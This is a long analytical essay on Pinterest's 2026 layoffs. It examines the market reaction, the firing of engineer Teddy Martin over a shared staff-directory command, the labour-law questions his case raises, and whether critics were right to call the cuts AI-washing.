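Investors may have disliked the AI plan itself. They might have thought Pinterest would spend the savings on engineers and computing without earning much in return, or that losing so many people would damage the business. Goldman's comment about the missing path to revenue fits this reading. According to Trefis' *PINS Stock Falls -15% In 6-day Spree On HSBC Downgrade To $24.90* (2026), HSBC's downgrade also increased concern over Pinterest's AI strategy, although AskTraders reported that HSBC's reasons were about hiring and the near-term outlook.

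Or investors may have taken the layoffs as a sign that managers had seen worrying sales figures not yet public, because Pinterest had been hiring for a year and then suddenly cut up to 15% of its staff. RBC, Wells Fargo and HSBC reasoned similarly, and the February results confirmed that sales were weak.

That doesn't prove that investors in general had guessed it in January. The average forecast for Pinterest's fourth-quarter revenue, compiled by Zacks, was $1.33 billion both on the day of the cut and a week later. Expected earnings per share slipped only from $0.67 to $0.66. If analysts had widely believed that the layoffs were a sign of a bad quarter, they should have lowered these numbers. They may have been worried about 2026 instead, as Wells Fargo was, or they may have waited for the results before updating their forecasts.

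The second fall in the shares, of 16.83% after the February results, is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the January price had not fully allowed for weak sales. Investors may have foreseen only part of the problem in January, or they may have sold then because of the AI plan and learned the bad news about advertising only in February.

The sales reading has better support on balance, because more of the analysts who gave a reason in January gave that one. The share price can't be used to decide between the readings, because Pinterest announced the layoffs, the AI spending, the sales reorganisation and the office closures in one filing, and investors reacted to all of them at once. The readings also overlap, since an investor might have accepted AI spending from a company with healthy sales but not from one that was losing advertisers.

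The share price can't show why the board cut jobs. Investors who suspected weak advertising was the reason were guessing, as journalists were, and neither group had seen the budget papers. The investors' guess still deserves some weight because they had money at stake.

### Whether blaming AI pleases investors

Critics of AI-washing often argue that companies mention AI because investors would rather hear about new technology than poor sales. Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, described a related pressure when Pinterest announced its cut. PPC Land quoted her as saying that many companies have to show investors that their AI spending is worthwhile and that they are making cuts elsewhere to pay for it.

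The fall in Pinterest's share price is poor evidence against the charge that the company used AI as a flattering explanation for the layoffs. Its managers had to choose their words before they knew how the market would respond, so they could have hoped that talking about AI would please shareholders and been wrong. The fall counts only against the broader claim that investors reliably reward companies for such explanations.

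The AI message may have helped. Without it, investors would have seen a company cutting jobs and reorganising its sales force two weeks before its results, and they might have sold even more. A fair test would compare companies that mentioned AI with companies that didn't, all in similar trouble and making similar cuts.

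## How employees reacted, and the dismissal of two engineers

Unlike investors and reporters, Pinterest's employees could see which desks had emptied and knew what managers had been telling their teams about AI. Few have spoken publicly under their own names. Two who did are Bonnie Kate Wolf, a designer laid off in January, and Teddy Martin, an engineer who kept his job in the layoffs but was fired days later for sharing a way to count the people who had been cut.

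### Testimony about the AI rationale

Wolf wrote on LinkedIn that in 2025 she had told her manager she was afraid of losing her job to AI. "I was told not to worry," she wrote, according to Information Age. At a staff gathering, she and her colleagues heard that "in the future" they would all be "managers of AIs". She took this to mean that she would supervise some kind of AI worker instead of designing things herself.

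Wolf, an icon designer and illustrator, was working on AI when Pinterest cut her job. Her projects included the company's AI assistant, according to the notes to *Where Do We Go With AI?*, Never Not Creative's podcast interview with her.

Wolf's memory of the gathering is the best evidence from an employee that Pinterest made some of the cuts in anticipation of what AI would do. Somebody there apparently expected AI to take over much of the hands-on design work. But "in the future" implies that AI wasn't doing it yet, and a company can want all its designers to manage AIs without planning to employ fewer designers. Information Age doesn't quote Wolf as saying that an AI system took over her work.

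Her AI projects are hard to reconcile with the company's explanation, because if Pinterest was moving money into "AI-focused roles", people already working on AI should have been among the safest. But it may have wanted engineers rather than illustrators for those roles, or it may have cut whole teams without considering each member's work. Her case is therefore evidence against a simple replacement of non-AI staff with AI staff, but not against reallocation in general.

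The reassurance she received doesn't show that anyone lied. Her manager gave it in 2025, and Pinterest's board probably didn't approve the plan until January 2026. A middle manager might not have known about it.

Martin and other employees were confused about who was losing their jobs and why, according to Feiner (2026) in *Pinterest said he violated laid-off colleagues’ privacy. Now he’s going public*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Martin felt that Pinterest had been unclear and had sometimes contradicted itself. Feiner gives no examples of the contradictions, so it's hard to judge whether Martin had noticed a real conflict or only the differences in emphasis between the company's statements.

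Accounts like these are most useful for judging whether AI had already replaced workers. Designers and engineers would know if it had taken over their own work or a colleague's. Neither Wolf nor the employees in Feiner's article described this in their published remarks. That is consistent with Pinterest's filing, in which the company did not claim that AI was already doing the work. But these accounts come from only a handful of the several hundred people who probably left, and people who accept severance pay often agree not to criticise their former employer.

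Employees are much less able to judge whether the board acted mainly because of AI or because of weak advertising. Most would have learned the official reason from the same email and meetings as everyone else.

### From the layoffs to the all-hands meeting

In the few days between Ready's email warning of layoffs and the meeting where he was to take questions from the whole company, employees tried to work out what was happening. One current employee told Feiner that many were watching the number of active users on Slack, the company's messaging system.

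Matt Madrigal, the chief technology officer, led a meeting for engineers during this period. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Andy Steingruebl, the chief security officer, told the engineers there that Pinterest's leaders would not distribute a list of laid-off employees, to protect those employees' privacy. The published accounts do not make clear whether Martin attended.

Martin then saw someone mention a command that would show the scale of the layoffs, and he shared it on Slack. A couple of hours later he noticed a Slack administrator had removed his post. He received no message saying he had done anything wrong.

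At 11:29 the next morning, Martin got an invitation to an urgent 15-minute meeting at 11:30. Pinterest dismissed him and, by his account, cited "gross misuse of privileged access". A human resources representative told him that his health insurance would end the following day, the last of the month. He had a toddler, a new house and a wife on medical leave.

Feiner doesn't date the dismissal, but the remark about insurance puts it on Friday 30 January, three days after Pinterest filed its plan with the SEC. Information Age dates Ready's all-hands meeting to the same day, and Feiner says the meeting came soon after the dismissal.

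In an audio recording of the meeting that CNBC obtained, Ready told employees that he expected "healthy debate and dissent" but that there was "a clear line between constructive debate and behavior that's obstructionist". He was apparently talking about the directory command, though he didn't name Martin in the quoted remarks. He also said Pinterest was at a "critical moment" and suggested that anyone "working against the direction of the company" should consider a job elsewhere, according to CBS News' *Pinterest fired 2 engineers who built an internal layoff tracker*.

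Ready justified this by describing Pinterest as a "small purpose-driven player" competing with the largest companies in history, and said it could succeed only if people worked together.

Pinterest confirmed in early February that it had dismissed two engineers. One was Martin, who gave his side two months later. The other engineer's name has not become public, and almost everything known about the episode concerns Martin.

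### What a directory query returns

Large companies keep an electronic staff directory with a record for every account. Each record usually includes the person's name, office and team, and whether the account is active. When someone leaves, the company deactivates their account.

Programs read these directories using a standard called LDAP (Lightweight Directory Access Protocol). Martin shared a command based on *ldapsearch*, a common tool that searches the directory and prints the matching records. His version counted the recently deactivated accounts at each office. The example below is invented.

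| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the directory for recently deactivated accounts | Ana, Chicago; Ben, Chicago; Cara, Toronto |
| Keep only the office from each record, and count | Chicago 2; Toronto 1 |

A computer has to find the records, including the names, before it can count them, so someone who leaves out the counting step sees the records themselves instead of only the totals.

The totals would have measured the layoffs only roughly. They would have included people who resigned that week and missed anyone in a country where Pinterest still had to consult staff before laying them off. They also weren't fully anonymous. If the command returned a count of one for an office of six, the other five employees could probably work out who had gone.

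The first news reports described a more elaborate tool. Euronews (2026) reported that the engineers' tool used information from Slack and other internal systems to create alerts when employees' names disappeared. A source at the company told CBS News that the engineers had built a tool to make a "master list" of everyone affected.

Employees soon disputed the company's account. Entrepreneur reported that several said the engineers had simply posted instructions for querying the existing directory, and CNBC updated its story to note that employees had contacted it to challenge that account.

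The simpler description of Martin's post is better supported. The current employee who spoke to Feiner had seen several forms of the command and said the one Martin shared did not output names. Pinterest's later statement didn't contradict this. The "master list" may refer to what the other engineer made, or to what the command could produce after a small change.

### How Pinterest's account changed

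In a statement to several news organisations in February, a Pinterest spokesperson said both engineers had written "custom scripts improperly accessing confidential company information" to find the names and locations of everyone dismissed, and had then shared the results more widely. The spokesperson said they did this after Pinterest had clearly told them it would not share such information.

Martin rejected nearly all of this. He said the command wasn't a custom script, used only information already open to all employees, and didn't show anyone's name.

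Ivy Choi, another spokesperson, gave Feiner a different explanation in April. She said the script "could be easily manipulated" to produce every name by leaving out its last line, and that another engineer had demonstrated this after Martin posted it. She also accused Martin of having "egged on others" to save data identifying laid-off colleagues before it expired.

| Question | Pinterest in February | Martin and his spokesperson | Pinterest in April |
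|---|---|---|---|
| What did the engineers share? | Custom scripts | An ordinary directory command | A script that others could easily change |
| Did it show names? | Yes, with locations | No, only totals by office | Yes, if someone left out the last line |
| Was the information private? | Yes, it was confidential | No, every employee could look it up | Yes, people may not want others to know they lost their jobs |
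| What else did Martin do? | No separate claim about him | He shared no personal information | He urged others to save the identities |

Douglas Farrar, Martin's spokesperson, argued that Pinterest was contradicting itself, because it had dismissed Martin for exposing names and was now admitting that his query hadn't exposed any.

The two accounts can be reconciled, but only just. The February statement was about two engineers together. If one posted a command that gave totals and the other changed it to give names, the pair had between them produced a list of names. But a reader would have thought that each of them had done it, and on the evidence now available that was wrong about Martin. It is also unclear whether the engineer who demonstrated the change was the other one Pinterest dismissed.

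Choi's technical point is believable, because the ldapsearch tool normally prints an identifier for each record it finds, and the identifier often contains a name or username. Any engineer who could read the command would have seen how to get the list, but could also have written the command without Martin's help. Pinterest's internal wiki had pages explaining how to query the directory, and the current employee said that the company's AI assistants would "happily tell you all about how to use it". The employee "wouldn't be surprised" if half the engineers had already run something similar.

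That makes the phrase "privileged access" less convincing, because in computing it usually means powers that only a few people have, such as an administrator's. This fact doesn't fully answer the privacy complaint, since a company can let staff look up a colleague's phone number in a directory and still object when they use the directory to find out who has lost their job.

The accusation that Martin urged colleagues to save the names is the most serious and the hardest to check. If he did, he can't have cared only about totals. Farrar answered that Martin never shared "any personally identifiable information about his coworkers", which doesn't address whether he urged others to save the names. Neither side has published the messages.

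### The people whose names were at stake

Pinterest said it was protecting the people who had left, and at least one of them agreed. This former employee, whom Feiner did not name, was "in shock" to learn that colleagues were sharing a tool that could reveal who had lost their jobs. The former employee had already lost control over so much, and felt that the tool could also take away their choice of whom to tell. They thought the employees sharing the command were "trolling the executive team".

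This is good evidence that Pinterest didn't invent the harm it described. It doesn't show how many people felt the same way, or whether anyone learned of this person's layoff from the command.

Others were less concerned about privacy. In a poll on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, nearly 200 respondents said that if they lost their jobs, they would want colleagues to be able to find out or would not mind. The poll is weak evidence because respondents chose whether to take part and were answering about a hypothetical layoff.

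The current employee thought Martin had been "bold" but not wrong, because he had used information people could already see and was trying to help them understand what was happening. Martin said he hoped the command would help his colleagues "stress less, focus more".

Martin's dismissal seems to have made at least some employees more afraid. The same employee said it "sent chills down my back" and took it as a warning to stay in line. Martin had a reputation for asking executives awkward questions. After he moved to another team, he learned that a former teammate had volunteered to "be Teddy" at a meeting where nobody else was speaking up.

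Martin believes Pinterest used the Slack post as an excuse to fire someone who challenged its decisions. The speed of the dismissal gives this some support. An administrator had already removed the post within a couple of hours, so Pinterest could have issued a warning instead. The current employee also said that another person who still worked there had shared a very similar command on Slack earlier in the year. If managers knew about that and did nothing, it would suggest they objected to Martin more than to the command.

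But Pinterest dismissed two people, and there is no sign that the other engineer was known for asking hard questions. Managers may have acted quickly because they worried that the names would spread further, particularly if Martin did encourage people to save them. The layoffs had also changed what the command revealed, since a list of deactivated accounts had previously shown mostly who had resigned.

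Quiroz-Gutierrez saw the dismissals as part of a wider shift in power from employees to employers. In early 2022, about 2.5% of American workers changed jobs each month, and companies tried hard to keep their staff. Sam DeMase, a career strategist at the job site ZipRecruiter, said chief executives now take a "more demanding" tone. In a weak job market, Ready could tell dissatisfied engineers to look elsewhere and worry less that the good ones would leave.

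### Whether the law protected the engineers

Most private-sector workers in the United States can be dismissed at any time for almost any reason. One exception is for *protected concerted activity*, meaning joint action by employees over their working conditions. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives workers this right whether or not they belong to a union, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces it.

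Two examples in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* show how ordinary such activity can be. A construction contractor fired five employees after several of them complained about dangerous conditions in a YouTube video. A hotel housekeeping service fired workers who led a letter-writing campaign against a $2-an-hour pay cut. After the NLRB brought cases against the employers, the construction workers received full back pay in a settlement, and two of the housekeepers received back pay and offers of their old jobs.

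The activity has to be on behalf of a group. In May 2026 the NLRB upheld Apple's dismissal of Ellen Shen, a software developer who had sent mass emails and Slack messages about her own problems with management, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026). Sending them to many colleagues did not make her grievance a shared one.

Martin's case looks stronger on this point, because layoffs affected everyone at Pinterest and his colleagues wanted the information too. Ben Sachs, a professor of labour law at Harvard, told Feiner that Section 7 protects employees who use information available to them to discuss working conditions, including layoffs. He said that, on a fair reading of the law, they stay protected even if the conversation reveals who has lost their job. The NLRB would look at how they got the information, whether it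 was confidential and what they did with it, he said. He also thought it "conceivable" that the agency would decide differently under the Trump administration.

Joshua Nadreau, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, was more doubtful. His firm represents employers, though not Pinterest. One difficulty he saw was that Pinterest hadn't meant employees to use the data in this way, even though they had access to it. He also thought motive mattered, because trying to reduce layoffs or make the process clearer could count as mutual aid, but wondering whether a friend in San Francisco had lost their job would not.

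By that test, totals for each office help Martin's case, because they show the scale of a layoff but are of little use for finding out about a friend. A saved list of names is harder to classify. Employees might want one to check whether the company had singled out older workers, for instance, or just out of curiosity. Choi's claim about what Martin told others to do could therefore matter more in a legal case than what his command printed.

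"We fully support our employees discussing layoffs with their colleagues and leaders," Choi said on Pinterest's behalf. A legal dispute would therefore be about whether employees may use the staff directory to inform such a discussion.

Google gave a similar reason, alleged breaches of its data security policies, when it fired Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers in 2019. Abril (2020) reported in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* that the NLRB brought a complaint in 2020 accusing the company of illegally firing them after spying on workers involved in labour organising. A complaint is only an accusation, but this one shows that the agency doesn't automatically accept data security as the real reason for a dismissal.

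### The salary spreadsheet ruling

A federal appeals court decided a similar case on 26 May 2026. Vermont Information Processing (VIP), which makes software for the drinks industry, was reorganising its staff in February 2022. Christopher Bendel, an engineer who disliked his proposed new role, compared salaries with a colleague and set up a shared spreadsheet so others could too. The next morning, he and three colleagues sent out the link during or just after a company-wide meeting about the reorganisation. About 25 people added their details. VIP's managers found the spreadsheet, locked Bendel's computer and fired him at around noon.

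In *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Pan, 2026), the court ruled that VIP had broken the law by firing him. Under the two-step test it used, the NLRB's lawyers must first show that protected activity was one of the employer's motives. The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed the person anyway. VIP admitted that the spreadsheet had played a part, so the argument was about its other reasons, and the court rejected all of them.

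VIP argued that it had objected to Bendel's disruption of the reorganisation, not to salary sharing as such. Judge Pan replied that an employer could then escape the law simply by describing its dislike of protected activity as a dislike of "disruption". By the same reasoning, if sharing the command was protected, Pinterest couldn't justify the dismissal with Ready's word "obstructionist".

VIP also said that Bendel had misused its computer systems. The court accepted that employers have a limited right to restrict such activity on their own systems, but found that the executives hadn't mentioned misuse when they decided to fire him. One had "kind of chuckled" at other developers' changes to the spreadsheet. VIP had no record of punishing anyone else for non-business use of its systems.

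Pinterest has a stronger case here because it cited misuse of access on the day it dismissed Martin. But the earlier Slack post of a similar command could weaken that case if managers knew about it and did not object.

The biggest difference is that VIP's employees typed in their own salaries, while nobody had asked the former employees in Pinterest's directory for permission. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how to weigh employees' right to discuss layoffs against the privacy of former colleagues, the hardest question in Martin's case.

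The court also deferred to the NLRB on the facts. It asked only whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion, and said it would have to accept such a conclusion even if it would have decided otherwise. The NLRB's weekly case summary (2026) lists McFerran, Prouty and Wilcox as the three board members who found against VIP in 2024. Of the three, only Prouty was still deciding cases in May 2026, alongside two newer members, Murphy and Mayer. If the current board ruled for Pinterest on similar facts, a court might well uphold that ruling too.

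The outcome was less favorable for Bendel's three colleagues, whom VIP had fired a day later after reading their chat messages. The court sent their cases back because the NLRB had relied on messages about general "workplace conditions" that weren't part of the original accusation. The D.C. Circuit's *Judgment* (2026) formally put the ruling into effect in August.

Technology workers still win some cases at the first stage. In July an NLRB judge found that the software company Atlassian had illegally sacked an engineer after a clash with its leaders on Slack, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* (2026).

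### Case 20-CA-383221

On 18 March 2026, an individual represented by the law firm Eisner Dictor & Lamadrid filed a charge against Pinterest with the San Francisco office of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The charge alleges an unlawful discharge and retaliation for concerted activity, according to the NLRB's online case record, *Pinterest, Inc* (2026).

The NLRB doesn't name the worker there or mention a tool, a directory or a Slack post. The timing and the allegation would fit either dismissed engineer, but also someone who was laid off and believes Pinterest chose them for speaking up. Two weeks after the filing, Farrar said only that Martin was "considering all his legal options", and Feiner wrote as though neither engineer had yet brought a complaint. Workers have six months to file a charge, so Martin could have waited until late July.

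The NLRB listed the case as open on 10 April, and no later ruling or settlement has come to light. NLRB staff investigate a charge, then dismiss it, settle it or bring a complaint before a judge. The wait can be long because charges are assigned only when an investigator has time, under rules that the agency's new general counsel has reaffirmed, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB’s Cemex Decision* (2026). The fact that the case is still open therefore doesn't show whether the charge is strong or weak.

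### Secrecy and the reasons for the cut

The dismissals don't show that Pinterest was hiding its real reasons for the layoffs. A company that was honestly moving money into AI might also have refused to publish a list of names, whether to protect people's privacy, avoid lawsuits or stop competitors from approaching the staff who remained. Pinterest also dismissed the two engineers for what they did after the layoffs, so its reasons for dismissing them can't explain why it cut several hundred other jobs.

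Martin's command counted people by office, which showed where Pinterest was shrinking but not what kind of work it was giving up. The current employee who spoke to Feiner had thought of running a similar query to see which areas of the business had lost the most people. The Irish Examiner's *Pinterest sacks two engineers for creating software to identify fired workers* noted that Pinterest never said which teams it was cutting. Using the command to count people by team would have provided that information without naming anyone.

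## Why critics called it AI-washing

Pinterest never said which teams it was cutting, so outsiders had to judge its explanation mostly from the wording of the filing and what other companies were doing. Most of the critics whose arguments were applied to Pinterest had not looked at the company. They were complaining about employers in general, and journalists used Pinterest as an example.

### From Forrester's report to the *New York Times*

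*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), the market research firm Forrester's press release for a forecast of AI's effect on American jobs, defines "AI washing" as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Forrester complained of the practice on 13 January 2026, two weeks before Pinterest filed its plan, so Pinterest's layoffs can't have been part of its evidence.

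At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, two executives told Reuters that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway. Singh (2026) repeated their remark in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to prioritize AI push, shares sink*, the Reuters story on Pinterest's filing, but did not suggest that Pinterest was one of those companies. Engadget reported that AI was the reason for Pinterest's cut, then added a few paragraphs later that some companies blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting.

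The *New York Times* published its article on AI-washing on Saturday 31 January, according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*. The version that the Oman Observer reprinted has one sentence on Pinterest, between Amazon and Hewlett-Packard (HP), and none of the sceptics who appear later mentions the company. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School and Molly Kinder, a senior research fellow at the Brookings Institution, were talking about employers who cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work. That describes HP better than Pinterest, since HP's chief executive had linked thousands of future job cuts to building AI into the company.

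Other outlets soon repeated the examples. Ha (2026), in *AI layoffs or ‘AI-washing’?*, summarised the *Times* article on 1 February, and Small (2026), in *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really ‘AI-Washing’?*, covered the same material a day later. TechSpot did too, as did the marketing site ContentGrip in *Are layoffs really about AI?*. The *Times* had written that AI was part of Pinterest's reason. The shorter versions omitted that qualification, and two of them also omitted the idea of reallocation.

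| Outlet | Pinterest's reason, as the outlet gave it |
|---|---|
| Oman Observer (*Times* text) | "partly because" it was moving resources to AI-focused roles |
| TechSpot | A reallocation of resources toward AI-focused roles |
| Small | "to reallocate resources to AI-focused roles" |
| Ha | Pinterest "blamed the technology" |
| ContentGrip | AI was "a key driver" |

Ha and ContentGrip also mentioned Pinterest right after giving the number of layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. That number can't include Pinterest's layoffs, because the company announced them in January 2026.

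### Who accused Pinterest itself

PPC Land came closest to a direct accusation. It cited a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which about a third of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce by 3% or more within a year. Pinterest was cutting up to 15%. PPC Land concluded that the company was either automating aggressively or carrying out a "workforce rationalization independent of stated AI strategy". But PPC Land overlooked reallocation, which can be as large as a company likes regardless of how much work AI can do.

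The same article also wrongly attributed to Pinterest the claim that the restructuring mainly affected jobs that AI automation had made redundant. Anyone who believed this would naturally have asked for evidence that AI was doing the work.

Others were more cautious. Jeremy Goldman said the cuts looked "more defensive than strategic", a criticism of Pinterest's strategy rather than its honesty. The HR Digest's *Pinterest layoffs in 2026 bring us circling back* (2026) reported a suspicion that businesses in general were AI-washing. In May, Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) grouped Pinterest with Coinbase, Block and Shopify, and noted that it is often hard to tell whether automation caused such layoffs or only helped justify them.

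In the class action over tariffs, shareholders attribute the layoffs to advertising trouble that they say Pinterest executives had hidden. The lead plaintiffs now include pension funds for painters, glaziers and Teamsters, according to Labaton. Another shareholder has brought a derivative suit, which is filed against executives on the company's behalf. Law360's *Pinterest Top Brass Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI, Ad Claims* reports that the suit accuses them of misleading statements about how well Pinterest's AI products performed. That accusation is close to AI-washing in the older sense of exaggerating AI to investors, and it could be true even if Pinterest was honest about the layoffs.

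### Forrester's argument

Forrester's argument has three premises, though it leaves the second and third unstated:

1. Many companies that announce AI layoffs have no tested AI system ready to do the work of the people who are leaving.
2. If no such system exists, AI has not taken those jobs.
3. If AI has not taken the jobs, the company is cutting them to save money.

It concludes that the cuts are financial and that AI is only a promise about the future.

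The evidence that companies aren't ready comes mostly from Forrester's clients. In the blog post *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, J.P. Gownder, a Forrester vice president and principal analyst, wrote that every week clients say their chief executive wants to lay off 20% of staff and replace them with AI, and ask how to do it. When Forrester asks whether they have a mature AI application for the work, nine times out of ten they don't, and "they haven't even started".

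This sample is skewed, because a company with a working system wouldn't need to ask Forrester how to replace people with AI. The true share of unprepared companies is probably lower than nine in ten. In an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US* (2026), Gownder still applied the figure to companies announcing AI layoffs in general. Forrester used the safer word "many" in its press release. The firm also sells advice on AI strategy, and Gownder ends his post by inviting readers to book a session.

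Gownder also told Visionary Marketing that a company needs 18 to 24 months to build an AI system that can do the jobs in question, "if it works at all". Somebody has to do the work in the meantime. He had seen employers fire people "because of AI" and hire a cheaper team in India three weeks later. Those employers were clearly using AI as a cover, but he didn't say how many there were.

The inference from an unready system to a financial motive is the weakest step in the argument. An employer that cuts jobs too early because it sincerely believes AI will soon do the work wants to save on wages, so its motive is both financial and about AI. Zillman (2026), in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, took Forrester's term to include layoffs made in "premature anticipation" of savings from AI.

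### The forecast behind the complaint

Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, about 10.4 million, by 2030. Gownder and Michael O'Grady, the firm's principal forecast analyst, started with O*NET, a US government database of the skills and tasks in more than 800 occupations. They compared those skills and tasks with what AI can do now and what they expect it to do later, and predicted the biggest job losses where the overlap was greatest.

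Forrester attributes half of the predicted job losses to generative AI, up from 29% in its 2023 forecast, and the rest to robots and other automation. It also expects AI to reshape 20% of jobs without eliminating them.

The forecast gives some reason to doubt employers who claim AI has suddenly made a fifth of their staff unnecessary, but it is a national average and depends on guesses about future AI. One company could lose 15% of its jobs to AI in a month while thousands of others lost none, and the national total could still be 6% by 2030.

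Gownder also argued that if AI were already doing the work of millions of people, output per worker should be rising quickly. US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the release of ChatGPT, compared with 2.7% a year between 1947 and 1973. This is a reasonable argument against mass replacement, but replacing a few hundred jobs at Pinterest would not visibly change the national figure.

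### Why executives might prefer to mention AI

Kinder told the *Times* why executives would talk about AI even if it wasn't ready. She said an anticipatory layoff lets them present themselves as "cutting-edge" and able to find savings. She called this a "very investor-friendly message", much more so than admitting that "the business is ailing".

Some survey evidence supports this. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. In it, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. Hiring managers don't usually write SEC filings, and an employer can emphasise AI without inventing its role. Still, the survey suggests that the temptation to overstate AI's role is common.

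Pinterest only partly fit the pattern Kinder described. It presented itself as committed to AI, but it gave investors no estimate of the savings, which was one of Goldman's complaints. A reason to exaggerate AI's role in the layoffs is also not evidence that Pinterest did so.

### How far the argument fits Pinterest

Pinterest's AI mainly served users and advertisers, so the company probably had no AI system ready to do most of the work of the people it laid off. Programming is the most likely exception. Gownder told The Daily Upside that software development is somewhat less open to AI-washing than other work, because AI can produce good code quickly. But Pinterest hasn't disclosed how many programmers it cut.

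Forrester's premise that AI isn't ready to fill the jobs being cut is probably true of most of the jobs at Pinterest. But it doesn't undermine the company's explanation, because Pinterest claimed only that it was moving resources to AI, not that AI would fill the jobs.

Calling the cut financial doesn't refute Pinterest's explanation either. Moving money from one group of employees to another is a financial decision, and Donnelly told analysts that Pinterest needed savings to help pay for computing.

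Forrester's argument does apply to any jobs that Pinterest cut because it expected the remaining staff to do more with AI, since those gains were still in the future. But the company has only hinted at such cuts, with phrases such as "AI adoption" and "ways of working", and nobody outside Pinterest knows what share of the layoffs they made up.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios that concrete productivity figures are another way to distinguish real AI job losses from a story that executives tell. Axios found that none of the four companies it named appeared to have given such figures on earnings calls before announcing cuts. About two weeks after announcing its layoffs, Pinterest said that AI generated about half of its new code, but that figure doesn't show how much more its engineers were getting done.

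Pinterest therefore fails Briggs's test, but the test is designed to detect replacement, not reallocation.

### What critics would have to prove about a reallocation

In Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (July 2026), written for heads of corporate communications, analyst Alexandra Earl described this kind of cut, observing that many companies were "slashing jobs in favor of AI investments". Gartner also calculated that AI productivity gains directly accounted for less than 1% of layoffs in 2025. That is a strong reason to doubt claims that AI replaced workers, but it doesn't show whether companies were cutting jobs to pay for AI.

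Critics could disprove Pinterest's explanation by showing either that the savings never went to AI or that Pinterest would have spent the same amount on AI without the layoffs. The second is harder to see from a company's accounts. Suppose a company approves $50 million of AI spending in September, when sales are good. Sales then fall, and in January it cuts jobs costing $50 million a year and announces that it is moving resources to AI. The amounts match and the AI spending is real, but the company had already decided on that spending. It cut the jobs to protect its profits after sales fell.

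To make this case against Pinterest, critics would need to know when the company committed to the AI spending and when it began planning the layoffs. Fortune's *Why Pinterest is going all in on open source AI* (March 2026) provides a little public evidence about the timing of its AI strategy. In it, Vicky Gkiza, a vice president of product management, said that a few months earlier Pinterest had moved away from relying on large general-purpose models and towards open-source models and compact models for its own uses.

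This suggests that Pinterest had a real AI strategy around the time it planned the cut. But Gkiza said cost was one reason for the change, and a cheaper approach to AI should have reduced the need to cut jobs. Donnelly's explanation was that Pinterest still needed more GPU capacity. Both could be right, since a company can pay less per use of a model and still spend more overall by using models much more often.

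Pinterest could also have paid for the extra computing by accepting lower profits. Donnelly wanted to keep Adjusted EBITDA at about 30% of revenue, so one could just as accurately say that Pinterest cut jobs to protect its profit margin from the cost of AI. Critics could add that Pinterest could afford some more chips, since it planned to buy back about $2 billion of its shares by the middle of the year, although Elliott's loan was to cover half of the buybacks. People who accept all of this could still disagree about whether AI was the main reason for the cut.

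### Replies in Pinterest's favour

Pinterest, unlike most of the clients Gownder described, already had AI products that worked. PPC Land reported that retailers using Performance+ campaigns saw a 24% higher "conversion lift", meaning extra purchases or other actions due to advertising, than retailers using only traditional campaigns. Retailers chose which kind to use, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Axios reported that Ready said in November 2025 that Pinterest's investments in AI were "paying off".

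Given this success, PPC Land questioned what further capabilities Pinterest needed that would justify a restructuring. One possible answer is that an AI product costs more to run as more people use it, and that Pinterest needed to keep up with much larger competitors.

Pinterest also listed a sales overhaul among its aims in the part of the filing that Interactive Brokers reproduced. A company trying to present the whole cut as an AI project would probably have left this out. But Pinterest announced the new approach to sales in January without saying that big advertisers were spending less, which would have been harder to admit.

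Pinterest's promise to "reinvest" is another point in its favour. In June, the company introduced an AI assistant for marketers and a shopping app called Ask Pinterest, according to *Pinterest launches AI-powered ad and shopping tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), so it was evidently still putting money into AI. But engineers may well have started on these products before the layoffs, and their release doesn't show that savings from the layoffs paid for them.

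### Whether "AI-focused" means anything

Critics can answer all these replies by pointing out that "AI-focused" could describe almost any job at Pinterest, so the company could have dismissed almost anyone and still called the result a move towards AI. Machine learning runs the home page, search and much of the advertising, so most engineers could qualify. A salesperson who persuades clients to try Performance+ could belong to a team that "drives AI adoption". Bonnie Kate Wolf lost her job even though she worked on the company's AI assistant.

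This objection to the wording is a good one, because outsiders could hardly prove Pinterest's description false. The company could have answered it by publishing how many jobs of each kind it was cutting and how many it planned to create. But companies often word filings loosely to limit their legal risk, even when they are telling the truth. The vagueness is a reason to give Pinterest's statement less weight, but it isn't evidence of another motive.

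Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Rehiring would be a poor test of whether Pinterest was AI-washing, because the company had said from the start that it would hire people with AI skills. It would count against Pinterest only if the new employees did much the same work as those who had left, and the term "AI-focused" is too vague for outsiders to tell.

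### Whether better AI since January changes the case

Forrester's premise about readiness applied to January 2026. Gownder wrote that AI was just the scapegoat "at least today", and he called the systems of the time "agent-ish", meaning not quite agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. AI agents have become much more capable since then. An employer that cuts jobs in December 2026 is more likely to have a system that can do the work, so critics now need to check each case instead of relying on Forrester's generalisation.

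An employer's plan to replace people doesn't prove that AI can do their jobs. According to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders decided to make teams 60% smaller because of AI, but Mark Zuckerberg then changed his mind.

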